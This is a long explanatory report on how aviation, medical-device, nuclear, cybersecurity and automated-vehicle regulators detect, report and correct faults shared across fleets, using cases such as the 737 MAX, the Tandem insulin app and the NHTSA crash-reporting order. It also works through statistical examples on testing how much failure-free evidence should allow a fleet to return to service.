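Aviation authorities can ground every aircraft of one type. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A flight-control program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines to add pilot instructions to their manuals, and the aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. In an internal analysis that December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected the fault.

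In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. China grounded the type the next day, and the FAA followed two days later. The instructions to pilots had kept the fleet in service despite a known common fault, and they depended on crews diagnosing the problem correctly and quickly amid multiple alarms.

The FAA let the aircraft return in November 2020, after 20 months. By then, MCAS compared two sensors and could activate only once per event, so a single bad reading could no longer keep forcing the nose down. Pilots had to train in a simulator. Each stored aircraft needed a sensor check and a test flight before it carried passengers, because fixing the design didn't ensure that an aircraft parked for over a year was fit to fly.

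Airlines took only a few days to fix nearly all of the Airbus A320-family aircraft restricted in November 2025. On 30 October, a JetBlue A320 had suddenly pitched down on a flight from Mexico to the United States, injuring passengers. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer running a recent software version. On 28 November, Airbus and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency told airlines to correct the fault before carrying passengers on the affected aircraft again. The fault affected about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service. Airlines fixed most of them by reinstalling the previous software version, which took a few hours per aircraft. By 1 December, fewer than 100 still needed work, according to Airbus.

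The A320 had a sound earlier software version to return to, whereas MCAS had been part of the 737 MAX from the start. This explains much of why the A320 was restricted for a weekend and the 737 MAX for 20 months. Grounding is also easier to justify for airliners than for robotaxis, because most passengers on a cancelled flight take another airliner, which is about as safe. A robotaxi operator that believes its cars are safer than human drivers has a reason to hesitate, because its passengers may switch to human-driven cars. That reason is weaker when the operator can stop driving on one kind of road and keep the rest of the service running.

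### What evidence should permit a return

The California DMV says it will review Waymo's corrections once the company provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV hasn't published how many successful encounters would be enough, but a minimum can be calculated statistically.

Suppose a car fails in a fraction p of its encounters with lane closures. The chance of n encounters in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

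(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a fleet completes n encounters without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 failure-free encounters, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failure-free encounters, or about 47,000 encounters if one failure occurs.

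The strength of the evidence depends on whether the operator counts deliveries or meetings with the barriers. In the invented fleet, robots meet the troublesome barrier layout on one delivery in 10,000, or twice a day. The repaired fleet would complete 30,000 deliveries in a day and a half but meet the barriers only about three times. Such a record would barely show that the fleet was doing better than before the repair, when it failed on one delivery in 10,000. To show that a robot fails at fewer than one barrier in 10,000, the operator would need 30,000 meetings with barriers, which would take about 41 years of ordinary work.

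The operator therefore has to create the encounters. It can set up barriers on a test track, replay recorded scenes in simulation, or send cars with safety drivers to real closures at night. If 100 test cars each passed ten closures a night, the fleet would log 30,000 encounters in a month. When a safety driver takes over, engineers must judge whether the car would have entered the closed lane. If they can't tell, they should count it as a failure.

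The formula also assumes that the encounters are independent and resemble those the fleet will meet later. Driving past the same cones 30,000 times shows only that the car can handle those cones. A simulation can run millions of encounters in a night, but if its designers didn't think of a cone knocked over by a lorry, none of the runs will include one. Reimer's objection to Waymo's safety figures also applies here. A clean record applies to the software version that produced it, and it becomes weaker evidence after any update that affects how a car perceives lanes or chooses between them.

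A clean record is more convincing when engineers also understand the cause of the failure, because the record alone could be luck. They have evidence of how the failure happens if the old software fails in a reconstructed scene and the new software passes the same scene and many variations of it. Waymo's construction-zone diagnosis left two possible faults open, so a regulator could reasonably have asked for separate tests of each before the cars returned in June. It could also have asked an outside body to choose the test scenes, since a company that writes both the repair and the test may miss the same problem in both.

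The required failure rate should depend on the harm a failure could cause. A robot that occasionally waits too long at a barrier doesn't need 30,000 trials, but a car that may reach a road crew at 65 mph arguably needs more than that.

### Returning in stages without a rushed patch

A staged return puts a few members back into service first and adds more if nothing goes wrong. It works very well against frequent failures. Suppose a bad repair makes robots fail on one delivery in 20. If all 1,000 robots return at once, there will be about 1,000 failures on the first day unless someone intervenes, compared with about ten if only ten robots return.

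Staging does much less against rare failures. If the fault causes one failure in 10,000 deliveries, ten robots that together make 200 deliveries a day will take 50 days on average to produce the first one, so a first week without failures is almost no evidence that the fault is fixed. The full fleet would produce a failure in half a day on average. In either case, the operator can expect one failure before it learns of the fault, so staging delays that failure but doesn't prevent it. Staging does reduce the number of further failures before the operator can react, which matters when several cars can enter the same closure in one night.

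The early stages should also include the conditions that caused the trouble. Waymo's public return to freeways began in Phoenix, where cars had missed ramp closures in April. The failures between cones in May happened in the Bay Area, as did the entry of three cars in November, so a clean start in Phoenix was weak evidence about the Bay Area.

Repairs may need to be released in stages, since an update sent to every member at once can do more damage than the fault it corrects. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers could no longer start and download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. The company later began releasing such updates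 in stages. In November 2026, experts linked outages at US banks and in the travel industry to hurried patching, with companies installing patches within hours of learning of a security flaw, often without full testing.

When an operator stages a repair, the members that wait for it keep the old fault. Waymo's school-bus update took 12 days to reach every car, and at least one of the 12 citations came during that time. An operator can reduce this risk by restricting cars until they have the update, for instance by keeping them away from schools at bus times. It should also keep the previous software version on each member, with a small separate program that can start it if the new one fails. A delivery robot whose software crashes after an update can then recover on the pavement without a technician.

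## Incident reporting in aviation, medicine, nuclear power and software products

Repairing one operator's fleet does not protect people near another company's machines with the same fault. For this reason, laws in civil aviation, medicine and nuclear power have for decades required companies to report such faults. In September 2026 the EU began requiring reports about most products that connect to a network, from laptops to industrial equipment.

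A reporting duty specifies which events must be reported, who must report them, which authority receives the report, when it is due, and what it must contain. A gap in any one of these can make the duty ineffective, even if the others are sound. If the law required the operator of the invented delivery fleet to report every injury within an hour, the operator still would not have to report a robot that rolled into traffic and hit nobody.

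### What triggers a report

European aviation has the broadest trigger for mandatory reporting, which covers many near misses. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* defines an occurrence as a safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so if left uncorrected. An occurrence must be reported if it may pose a significant risk and falls into a listed category, such as a system malfunction or a near collision.

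US aircraft manufacturers have a separate duty to report under 14 CFR 21.3. A company that holds the approval for a design must report any failure that caused one of a list of dangerous events, such as a fire or a flight-control malfunction. Once a part has left the company's quality system, the company must also report any defect in it that could cause such an event. But the rule, as reproduced by ARSA (2023), a trade association for aircraft repair firms, exempts failures that the company attributes to improper maintenance or use. The company may therefore have to judge whether its own design or someone else's mistake caused the failure.

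In the United States, eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires a medical device manufacturer to report when information reasonably suggests that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. For example, if an infusion pump stops and a nurse standing beside it prevents any harm to the patient, the manufacturer may still have to report the malfunction.

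Nuclear suppliers may have to report a defective part before anything has failed, even if the part is a badly made valve that has not yet been installed. The US rule, 10 CFR Part 21, requires a supplier that finds a part departing from its purchase specification to determine whether the difference could create a "substantial safety hazard". eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* defines this as a loss of safety function that greatly reduces the protection of public health and safety.

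The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products, has two much narrower triggers for reporting. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, a security flaw that an attacker is known to have used. The other is a severe incident, which harms or could harm a product's ability to protect important data or functions, or lets malicious code run. A newly discovered flaw with no evidence of malicious use doesn't require a report, as Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* points out. A programming mistake that makes a robot misread a barrier probably doesn't either, even if the robot injures someone, because no attacker is involved and the product's security is intact.

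### Who reports, to whom and what

EU aviation law places the duty to report first on individuals, including pilots, designers, mechanics, air traffic controllers and the people who fuel and load aircraft. They normally report to their employer, which passes the details to a national authority or to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). A mechanic's report can therefore start the process before a manager has decided whether the problem matters.

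US hospitals have to report fewer medical device problems than manufacturers do. According to FindLaw, hospitals must report a death to both the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer alone, if they know who made the device. Only the manufacturer has to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, and only if it finds out about it, so the FDA may never learn of a near miss that a hospital doesn't report.

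Part 21 makes nuclear reporting a personal duty of a company's directors and responsible officers, who can face a civil penalty if they knowingly fail to report. The rule also covers firms that supply safety-related parts to power stations, but exempts suppliers of ordinary commercial goods. A company that tests an ordinary part and accepts it for safety use must then report any defects in it. A robotaxi maker that buys a general-purpose camera is in a similar position, since the camera's maker may not know that anyone's safety depends on it.

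Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers report through a single online platform to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT). According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the duty extends to components bought from others, once the manufacturer confirms that its own product is affected. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that organisations that maintain open-source software must also report, to the extent that they are involved in developing the product. Medical devices fall outside the Act because they have their own rules, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

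Of the four regimes, the nuclear one requires the report contents most useful for dealing with a fault shared by many units. The written report must give the number and location of all defective components, including those the supplier is still making or delivering. It must also describe the correction, who is responsible for it and how long it will take, and include any advice to customers. A similar report from the developer of the delivery robots would list every operator with the faulty software and how many robots each one runs.

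Medical device manufacturers must include in their incident reports any information they could obtain by contacting the hospital or testing the device, and they must investigate the cause of each event. European aviation reports follow a standard format and include a risk rating, so that analysts can compare events from different countries.

### Deadlines and when they start

| Regime | Trigger | First report | Later reports |
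|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, EU | Occurrence in a listed category that may pose a significant risk | Individual: 72 hours from awareness. Organisation: 72 hours from awareness | If there is a risk, preliminary analysis within 30 days and final results in principle within three months |
| Aviation, US design holders | Listed failure, malfunction or defect | 24 hours after determining that it occurred | None fixed in this rule |
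| Medical devices, US manufacturers | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if repeated | 30 calendar days from awareness | Supplement when missing information arrives |
| The same, urgent cases | Event needs urgent remedial action, or the FDA asks for fast reports | 5 working days | As above |
| Medical devices, US hospitals | Death or serious injury | 10 working days from awareness | Annual summary |
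| Nuclear components, US | Defect or non-compliance that could create a substantial safety hazard | Evaluation within 60 days of discovery, a director told within 5 working days of its completion, regulator told within 2 days after that | Written report within 30 days after the director learns of it |
| Digital products, EU | Actively exploited vulnerability | Warning within 24 hours of awareness, notification within 72 hours | Final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |
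| Digital products, EU | Severe security incident | Warning within 24 hours of awareness, notification within 72 hours | Final report within one month after the notification |

*21 CFR Part 803*, an online summary of the device rules, also gives the five-day limit. The limit applies when a manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. A manufacturer can decide this is necessary from a trend across many complaints or from one bad event.

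The table's deadlines for US aircraft manufacturers and medical device manufacturers start at different points. A device manufacturer's 30 days begin when it receives information from any source that reasonably suggests a reportable event, whereas an aircraft manufacturer's 24 hours begin only after it has determined that the failure occurred. The FAA's *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements* outlines a process in which the company investigates an event before deciding whether to report it. An aircraft manufacturer that took five weeks to decide could still report on time, while a device manufacturer would already be late.

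The starting point also matters for digital products. According to Mondaq, European Commission guidance treats a manufacturer as aware once it is reasonably certain that an attack or severe incident has happened. The manufacturer may make an initial assessment before then, but must do so as soon as possible. This means authorities don't receive a report of every odd log entry, but a slow company can argue that it wasn't certain yet.

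Under the nuclear deadlines, a supplier could take about 69 days to report a problem to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC): 60 days to evaluate it, about a week to tell a director and two more days to tell the NRC. The 60 days begin only when someone completes the document that first identifies the problem. If the evaluation takes longer, the supplier must send the NRC an interim report by day 60. These limits suit a part with a hidden weakness in a plant that has several other layers of protection, but they would be too long for a robotaxi fleet.

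Suppose the invented delivery fleet has the software fault that sends two robots a day into traffic, and the operator changes nothing before its report is due. The authority would hear after about two more failures with a 24-hour deadline, six with a 72-hour deadline, 60 with a 30-day deadline and 138 with the nuclear timetable. A responsible operator would stop its own robots long before that, but other operators would still be running the same software.

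### Why reports come in stages

The Cyber Resilience Act requires three reports, each more detailed than the one before. With a single deadline, a company would have to report either before it understood what had happened or too late for the authority to protect anyone.

The early warning, due within 24 hours, can be very short. The manufacturer states where in the EU the product is on sale, as far as it knows, and, for a severe incident, whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act. NCSC Ireland tells manufacturers not to delay the warning for a deep technical analysis. This information is enough for the CSIRT to alert its counterparts in the other countries concerned, who can then look for the same problem there. Two early warnings from different manufacturers may also point to a component that both bought from the same supplier, a connection neither manufacturer could see alone.

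The 72-hour notification describes the general nature of the problem, what the manufacturer has done about it and what users can do. The authority can then give practical advice, for example to disconnect a device or switch off one feature. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. If it doesn't do so in time, the CSIRT may inform them.

The final report covers severity and impact. For an incident, it must also give the likely root cause, and for a vulnerability, it must describe the security update or other correction. An authority can use the report to judge whether the repair addresses the cause or only the symptom. However, the final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, so a manufacturer that never produces one never reaches the deadline. The CSIRT can ask for an intermediate report in the meantime.

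The older regimes also split reporting into stages, though in different ways. A medical device manufacturer reports what it knows, explains what is missing and sends a supplement later. A European airline reports within 72 hours and, if it finds a safety risk, has 30 days to send any preliminary results.

Staged reporting requires the first report while the engineers who understand the fault are busy stopping it, and some early warnings will turn out to be false. The Act reduces the risk of reporting early and being wrong, because a notification doesn't in itself increase the company's liability. Fast sharing can also help attackers if details of an unrepaired flaw leak. In exceptional cases a CSIRT may therefore delay passing a notification to other countries, but it has to tell ENISA why and for how long. A fault that makes a robot misjudge a kerb is usually much safer to share, since it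 can occur without anyone breaking in.

### A faulty insulin pump app

On 12 February 2024, the US company Tandem Diabetes Care released version 2.7 of an iPhone app for its insulin pumps. A software fault could make the app crash over and over. The phone restarted it each time, and the repeated Bluetooth connections drained the pump's battery. A pump with a flat battery stops delivering insulin, which can cause dangerously high blood sugar within hours.

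Complaints followed within weeks. Under the ordinary FDA rule, Tandem had 30 days to report each complaint that suggested a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one. Even if a complaint had arrived on the day of the release, the report would not have been due until 13 March. If Tandem had concluded that the fault needed urgent action to protect public health, it would have had only five working days.

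On 26 March, 43 days after the release, Tandem sent users an urgent notice to install version 2.7.1 or later. Under a separate FDA rule, a company has ten working days to report such a correction after starting it. By 15 April, Tandem had received 224 reports of injury and none of death. Some may have come from people who recognised the problem only after reading the notice, so the total doesn't show how fast injuries were occurring. In May, the FDA publicly placed the recall in its most serious class. The recall covered 85,863 devices in the United States.

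The correction had no single end date because each phone kept the fault until its owner installed the new version. Tandem could release a repair to everyone at once, but it didn't own the devices, as Waymo does its robotaxis. The notice to users came about six weeks before the FDA's public classification. When a software fault develops quickly, a manufacturer that messages users directly may protect more people than anything the authority does later.

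### What other users receive

In aviation, one report can lead to an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft or part. The directive lists the affected models, the work required and the time allowed. An operator that misses the deadline cannot legally fly the aircraft. A manufacturer's service bulletin is usually advice unless a directive makes it compulsory. EASA issued an emergency directive for the A320 in November 2025.

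Sometimes a temporary procedure reaches other crews long before a repair does. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down off Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. A unit that supplies flight data had sent false readings, and the flight-control software had acted on them. Later that month, Airbus sent operators a procedure for switching off the suspect unit. On 27 December, the unit on another Qantas A330 failed in a similar way, and the crew followed the procedure and landed safely. One flight can't show that the procedure prevented a second dive, but the crew had it because of the October accident. EASA made a procedure compulsory by emergency directive in January 2009, and Airbus later redesigned the software.

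The European equivalent for medical devices is a field safety notice, in which the manufacturer tells users about a risk and how to respond. The manufacturer shows the authority a draft first, except in urgent cases. A notice may tell a hospital to withdraw a device, install an update or check a setting. Unlike an airworthiness directive, it depends on the hospital knowing which devices it owns and where they are, so a ward that borrowed a pump from another ward may never see the notice.

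The danger of a defective nuclear part often depends on where the customer installed it, so the supplier may be unable to evaluate the defect. In that case, the supplier must tell its customers within five working days so that they can evaluate it themselves. Suppliers must also keep a list of the buyers of each part for ten years after delivery. A software developer that sells to several robot operators would need a similar list, showing which version each operator runs.

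Authorities can also share information across borders. EU countries must send aviation reports to a shared European database within 30 days of entering them in their national databases. EASA's *What is the reporting flow implied by the Regulation?* gives them two months to send updates after follow-up work. If a country finds something that may require action elsewhere, it must tell the authority there as soon as possible. The FAA's *Order 8010.2A* (2024) provides for collecting reports of in-service failures in one place, where an analyst can connect them.

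### What the regimes miss

An authority can't count events nobody reports, so measuring under-reporting requires a second source. In 1986, the US General Accounting Office compared the device problems hospitals had experienced with the reports that reached the FDA. It found that fewer than 1 per cent of the problems had been reported, and that the more serious ones were even less likely to be reported. If the authority heard of only one failure in 100 in the invented fleet, two failures a day would produce one report every 50 days, which is far too few to reveal a common fault.

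The 1986 figure is a poor guide to today's rate because Congress made reporting compulsory for hospitals in 1990, partly in response to such findings. Before then, manufacturers had to report but hospitals did not. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine was overdosing patients in the mid-1980s, under those rules. The figure is better evidence of how little reaches an authority when the people closest to a failure can choose whether to report it. Hospitals still have that choice for malfunctions that injure nobody.

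Everhart and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2025) studied how promptly manufacturers reported events to the FDA, using more than four million reports sent between 2019 and 2022. About 71 per cent arrived within 30 days of the company learning of the event, and about 9 per cent took more than 180 days. Around 15 per cent had missing or invalid dates, so the true share of late reports could be considerably higher. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the reports known to be late, which suggests that lateness has more to do with a few companies' habits than with a general reluctance to report. The study couldn't include events that manufacturers never reported.

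Even a timely report may not reach the people who need it. For about 20 years, the FDA let some device manufacturers file summaries of familiar problems instead of individual public reports. Doctors searching the public database didn't see these summaries. After journalists drew attention to the programme, the agency ended it in 2019 and released more than five million of the hidden reports.

Report counts are also hard to interpret. Device manufacturers send the FDA thousands of reports a day, which seldom show how many devices are in use or how often they are used. Ten reports about one pump could mean that it is worse than a rival with five, or that it has ten times as many users. Publicity can also prompt more reports, as it may have done with the Tandem app. Fleet operators could interpret their counts much more reliably, because they know how many machines they run and how far each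 has travelled.

Even a complete report doesn't guarantee a sound decision. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA let the plane keep flying although the agency knew of the fault.

The Cyber Resilience Act is too new to judge. After attacks on refrigeration systems on 1 and 2 November 2026, EU agencies used a joint warning to remind manufacturers of their duty to report, according to WAM's *EU urges action to counter cyberattacks targeting refrigeration systems* (2026). ENISA's first report on trends in the notifications isn't due until September 2028. But there is already evidence that fast reporting may not lead to fast repair. In an ENISA survey described in Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026), 45 per cent of companies that manage IT services for others took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. Even if a manufacturer warned the authorities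 within 24 hours and published a fix within a week, many of its customers would still be running the faulty version three months later.

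## Incident reporting for automated vehicles and drones

The United States has general laws on reporting failures of aircraft and medical devices, but not of robotaxis. For robotaxis, it relies mainly on an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021 to a list of named companies. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

### Who must report, and which crashes

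In May 2026 the list had 106 companies, including carmakers, robotaxi operators and firms that supply only driving software. A company that isn't on the list does not have to report under the order until NHTSA adds it.

The order covers two kinds of system. An automated driving system, such as a robotaxi's, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A Level 2 driver assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must pay attention throughout.

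The order defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The automated car doesn't have to hit anything. If it brakes sharply and two cars behind it collide, an allegation that the braking contributed is enough for the crash to count.

The company must report a crash only if the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. Without this margin, the company would not have to report a crash in which the system returned control to the driver one second before impact. A failed attempt to switch the system on during that period also counts.

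A crash is due within five calendar days if it had any of these results:

- a death
- a trip to hospital for treatment
- a blow to a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag deployment in any vehicle
- a tow-away of any vehicle, if the crash involved an automated driving system

Companies report less serious crashes of automated driving systems by the 15th of the following month. They include a crash if they expect property damage to exceed $1,000. If they expect less damage, they include it only if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. For example, they report a robotaxi that does $200 of damage to a bollard, but not one that another driver bumps at a red light, causing the same amount of damage. Companies don't file monthly reports for Level 2 systems.

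The five days start when the company has notice of the crash. A news story or a customer's complaint counts as notice, even if the company hasn't checked it. This is much stricter than the rule for US aircraft manufacturers, whose deadline starts only after they have determined that a failure occurred. A late or untruthful report can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day.

### What the 2025 amendment removed

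Before June 2025, companies had one day to report a death, a hospital case or a crash involving a vulnerable road user, and ten days to send an update. They now have five days for the first report and send updates only when they learn something new. The amendment also removed several other duties:

- monthly reports from companies with no crashes to report
- second reports of the same crash from companies with nothing to add
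- reports of minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated car

In *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), NHTSA argues that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, although its own follow-up often began several days later. It adds that most companies contact it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. But companies then decide which crashes are noteworthy, a judgement that a fixed deadline is supposed to replace. In the invented delivery fleet, which has two failures a day, four extra days would mean eight more failures before the authority heard of the first.

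NHTSA estimates that the order now takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. That is about ten people's full-time work, shared among more than 100 companies. The true figure may be lower, because the estimate assumes about 5,425 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving systems. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a June 2026 legislative hearing, reports 927 in the previous 12 months. Crashes could rise to the assumed number as fleets grow, but reporting time alone is a weak reason to collect less data.

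### The 2026 renewal and Consumer Reports' objections

A US agency needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, before it can require the public to supply information. NHTSA's last approval was granted in March 2023 for three years. In May 2026 the agency requested another three years in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). It had received 14 comments on the plan, most of them supportive, and left the order unchanged. It rejected requests to collect data on near misses and mileage and to require independent verification of the reports. The order itself lasts until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

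Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation that tests cars, was one of the supporters, but its *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called the rule on notice a significant weakness. It cited two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford learned of the first, in San Antonio, from a social media post two weeks later, and of the second, in Philadelphia, when federal investigators contacted it a month after the crash. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but it hadn't designed that data link to send crash reports. Consumer Reports wants any company that can monitor its cars to be required to look for crashes.

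In response to comments on its definition of notice, NHTSA said that the definition already covers information from any source. This doesn't answer the objection, because a company that chooses not to look for such information can still go weeks without notice. This gap matters much less for robotaxis, because their operators monitor every car and would normally know of a serious crash within minutes.

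Consumer Reports also objected to secrecy. A company can ask NHTSA to withhold three parts of a report from the public: the name of the software version, whether the car was within its operating domain, and the written account of the crash. Other operators would need these parts most to recognise a common fault. The version shows which other cars could have the fault, and the written account shows whether two crashes happened in the same way. NHTSA sees the full text, but state governments don't. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details are trade secrets, but argues that the account of a crash on a public road rarely is.

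### Why the crash counts can't rank operators

NHTSA publishes the reports every month and describes the limits of the data in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. One crash can appear several times because a company updated its report or because two companies held different information. The agency gives matching reports a shared incident number, but a missing or mistyped vehicle number can prevent the match. In earlier years, some companies also recorded Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse. A company whose cars send back a lot of data will learn of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, so it can look worse in the data.

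The largest gap is that companies don't have to report how many cars they run or how far those cars travel. Suppose operator A reports 550 crashes in a year and operator B reports 80. All figures in this table are invented.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported | 550 | 80 |
| Miles driven | 200 million | 50 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 2.75 | 1.6 |
| City: crashes and miles | 540 in 180 million | 40 in 10 million |
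| City: crashes per million miles | 3 | 4 |
| Freeway: crashes and miles | 10 in 20 million | 40 in 40 million |
| Freeway: crashes per million miles | 0.5 | 1 |

Operator A has a lower crash rate than operator B both in the city and on the freeway, but its raw crash count is almost seven times B's. Dividing by mileage reduces the gap, and A's overall rate remains higher only because it does 90 per cent of its driving in the city, where both operators crash more often. A fair ranking therefore needs mileage for each type of road, and ideally for weather and time of day as well.

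NHTSA says the order is an early-warning tool and that it never meant the data to be used for scorecards. That is a reasonable defence of the order, since an investigator can ask for an operator's mileage later, but it is also a good reason to distrust any ranking based on the published files.

### California's reports on failures other than crashes

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Its DMV had mostly learned of stalled robotaxis from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly paper. Companies with permits must now report several things besides crashes:

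- vehicle immobilisations, in driverless testing and in commercial service
- failures of the driving system or another vehicle system that prevent the car from driving reliably
- hard braking, during testing only
- miles travelled

California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* defines hard braking as losing at least 3 metres per second (about 11 km/h) while slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Only braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher counts. Sudden braking is worth tracking because 58 per cent of the automated-vehicle crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, according to a study that the Assembly paper cites.

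An immobilisation is a stop in an active traffic lane after which a person has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The report includes how long the stop lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks. It must also include whether several of the company's cars stopped at once, which is a direct check for a shared fault.

If the San Francisco power cut happened again, the definition would miss most of the stoppages. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes, gets advice from a remote worker and then drives off by itself isn't immobilised under the rule. The known manual retrievals came to only about 4 per cent of the stoppages that Waymo recorded on the day of the power cut. Under California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), these reports are also monthly or quarterly, so they can reveal patterns but will arrive too late to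 stop a spreading fault.

Since 1 July, police have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the company 72 hours to forward the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as a possible danger to others. The notice carries no fixed penalty, but a company that misses the deadline can lose its permit. The Assembly paper points out that police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the agency may not know if a company fails to forward a notice.

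The DMV can separately demand information about traffic violations or risky behaviour, according to a summary by Inside Global Tech. Under the 2018 rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so in August 2023 it had to negotiate with Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. It can now limit the number of cars, the area, the type of road, the speed, the weather or the hours, or require a safety driver. Its freeway ban on Waymo left the company's city service running. To get a restriction lifted, a company submits data showing how it has corrected the problem.

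Federal policy could weaken these rules. NHTSA wants consistent national requirements to replace what it calls a patchwork of state laws. In July 2026 the US transport secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that could override state law, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). He also asked for national data-sharing. If Congress overrode California's reporting rules without adding similar ones, regulators would again have to learn about stalled cars from social media.

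### Britain, the EU, the UN and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to monitor and report publicly on how approved vehicles perform. Each approved vehicle must have a company that answers for how it drives, and a service with no driver on board needs a licensed operator. The Act lets ministers require these companies to collect and share data, and it provides for inspectors to investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame. It leaves the detailed list of reportable events and the reporting deadlines to later regulations. In 2025 the government said it would allow pilot services from spring 2026 and aimed to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027.

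The EU already requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to report more than crashes. Under its 2022 approval rules, they must tell the authorities without delay about safety-critical events, such as a collision that injures someone while the system is driving. They have a month to report certain other problems that they need to correct, and they also send a yearly report. The events to track include driving outside the operating domain and failing to reach a minimal risk condition when necessary. A car that entered a closed motorway lane could therefore appear in a report even if it hit nothing. Few such vehicles are on European roads, so there is little experience of how well manufacturers comply.

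UN rules apply in more countries. UN Regulation 157, on lane-keeping systems for motorways, already requires manufacturers to monitor safety incidents and report critical ones to the authority that approved the vehicle. The UN rules of June 2026 extend monitoring and reporting to automated driving in general. A UN regulation usually takes effect at least six months after countries receive formal notice, so the new rules are unlikely to bind anyone before 2027. The United States approves vehicles under a different system and doesn't apply UN regulations of this kind.

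China's 2021 trial rules for road tests and demonstration services give a company 24 hours to report a crash to local authorities if it kills or seriously injures someone or wrecks a vehicle. The Wuhan stoppage caused collisions but no reported injuries, so most of the stopped cars would probably not have triggered that duty. The draft national standard that followed in June 2026 creates no duty until the government adopts it. Reporting to a regulator also doesn't by itself warn other operators, who still haven't learned what caused the stoppage.

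### Drones

US reporting rules for drones depend heavily on injury and damage. Under Part 107, the FAA's ordinary rules for drones under 55 pounds, the pilot in charge has ten days to report a serious injury, a loss of consciousness, or more than $500 of damage to anything except the drone. The National Transportation Safety Board requires immediate notice of a death or serious injury, and of substantial damage to a drone that has an airworthiness certificate or approval. If a small delivery drone loses power and crashes on an empty pavement, usually neither rule requires a report, even if 500 other drones have the same faulty battery.

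Flights beyond the pilot's sight matter most for fleets because they let one person supervise many drones. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules for these flights, called Part 108. Companies would hold a permit for smaller operations or a certificate for larger ones, and responsibility would rest mainly with the company instead of an individual pilot. Operators and manufacturers would have reporting duties. Until a final version takes effect, such flights need individual approvals, and the FAA can attach reporting conditions to each.

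The EU's reporting law for crewed aviation also applies to drones whose operators need an authorisation, a certificate or a declaration. This includes most commercial flights beyond the pilot's sight. These operators must report many near misses, normally within 72 hours. Drones in the lowest-risk category are exempt unless someone is killed or seriously injured, or a crewed aircraft is involved. If a parcel drone lost its radio link and came down in a garden without hurting anyone, the operator would probably have to report it in the EU, but not in the US under Part 107.

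### Four events under the US federal order

The table applies the federal order, and then California's rules, to a robotaxi with no driver on board.

| Event | Federal report | What would change the answer | California report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car drives into floodwater | None | It hits an object and causes damage | Immobilisation, if someone has to retrieve it from a traffic lane |
| Car enters a closed road | None | It hits a worker, or damages a barrier | Police notice, if an officer sees it and issues one |
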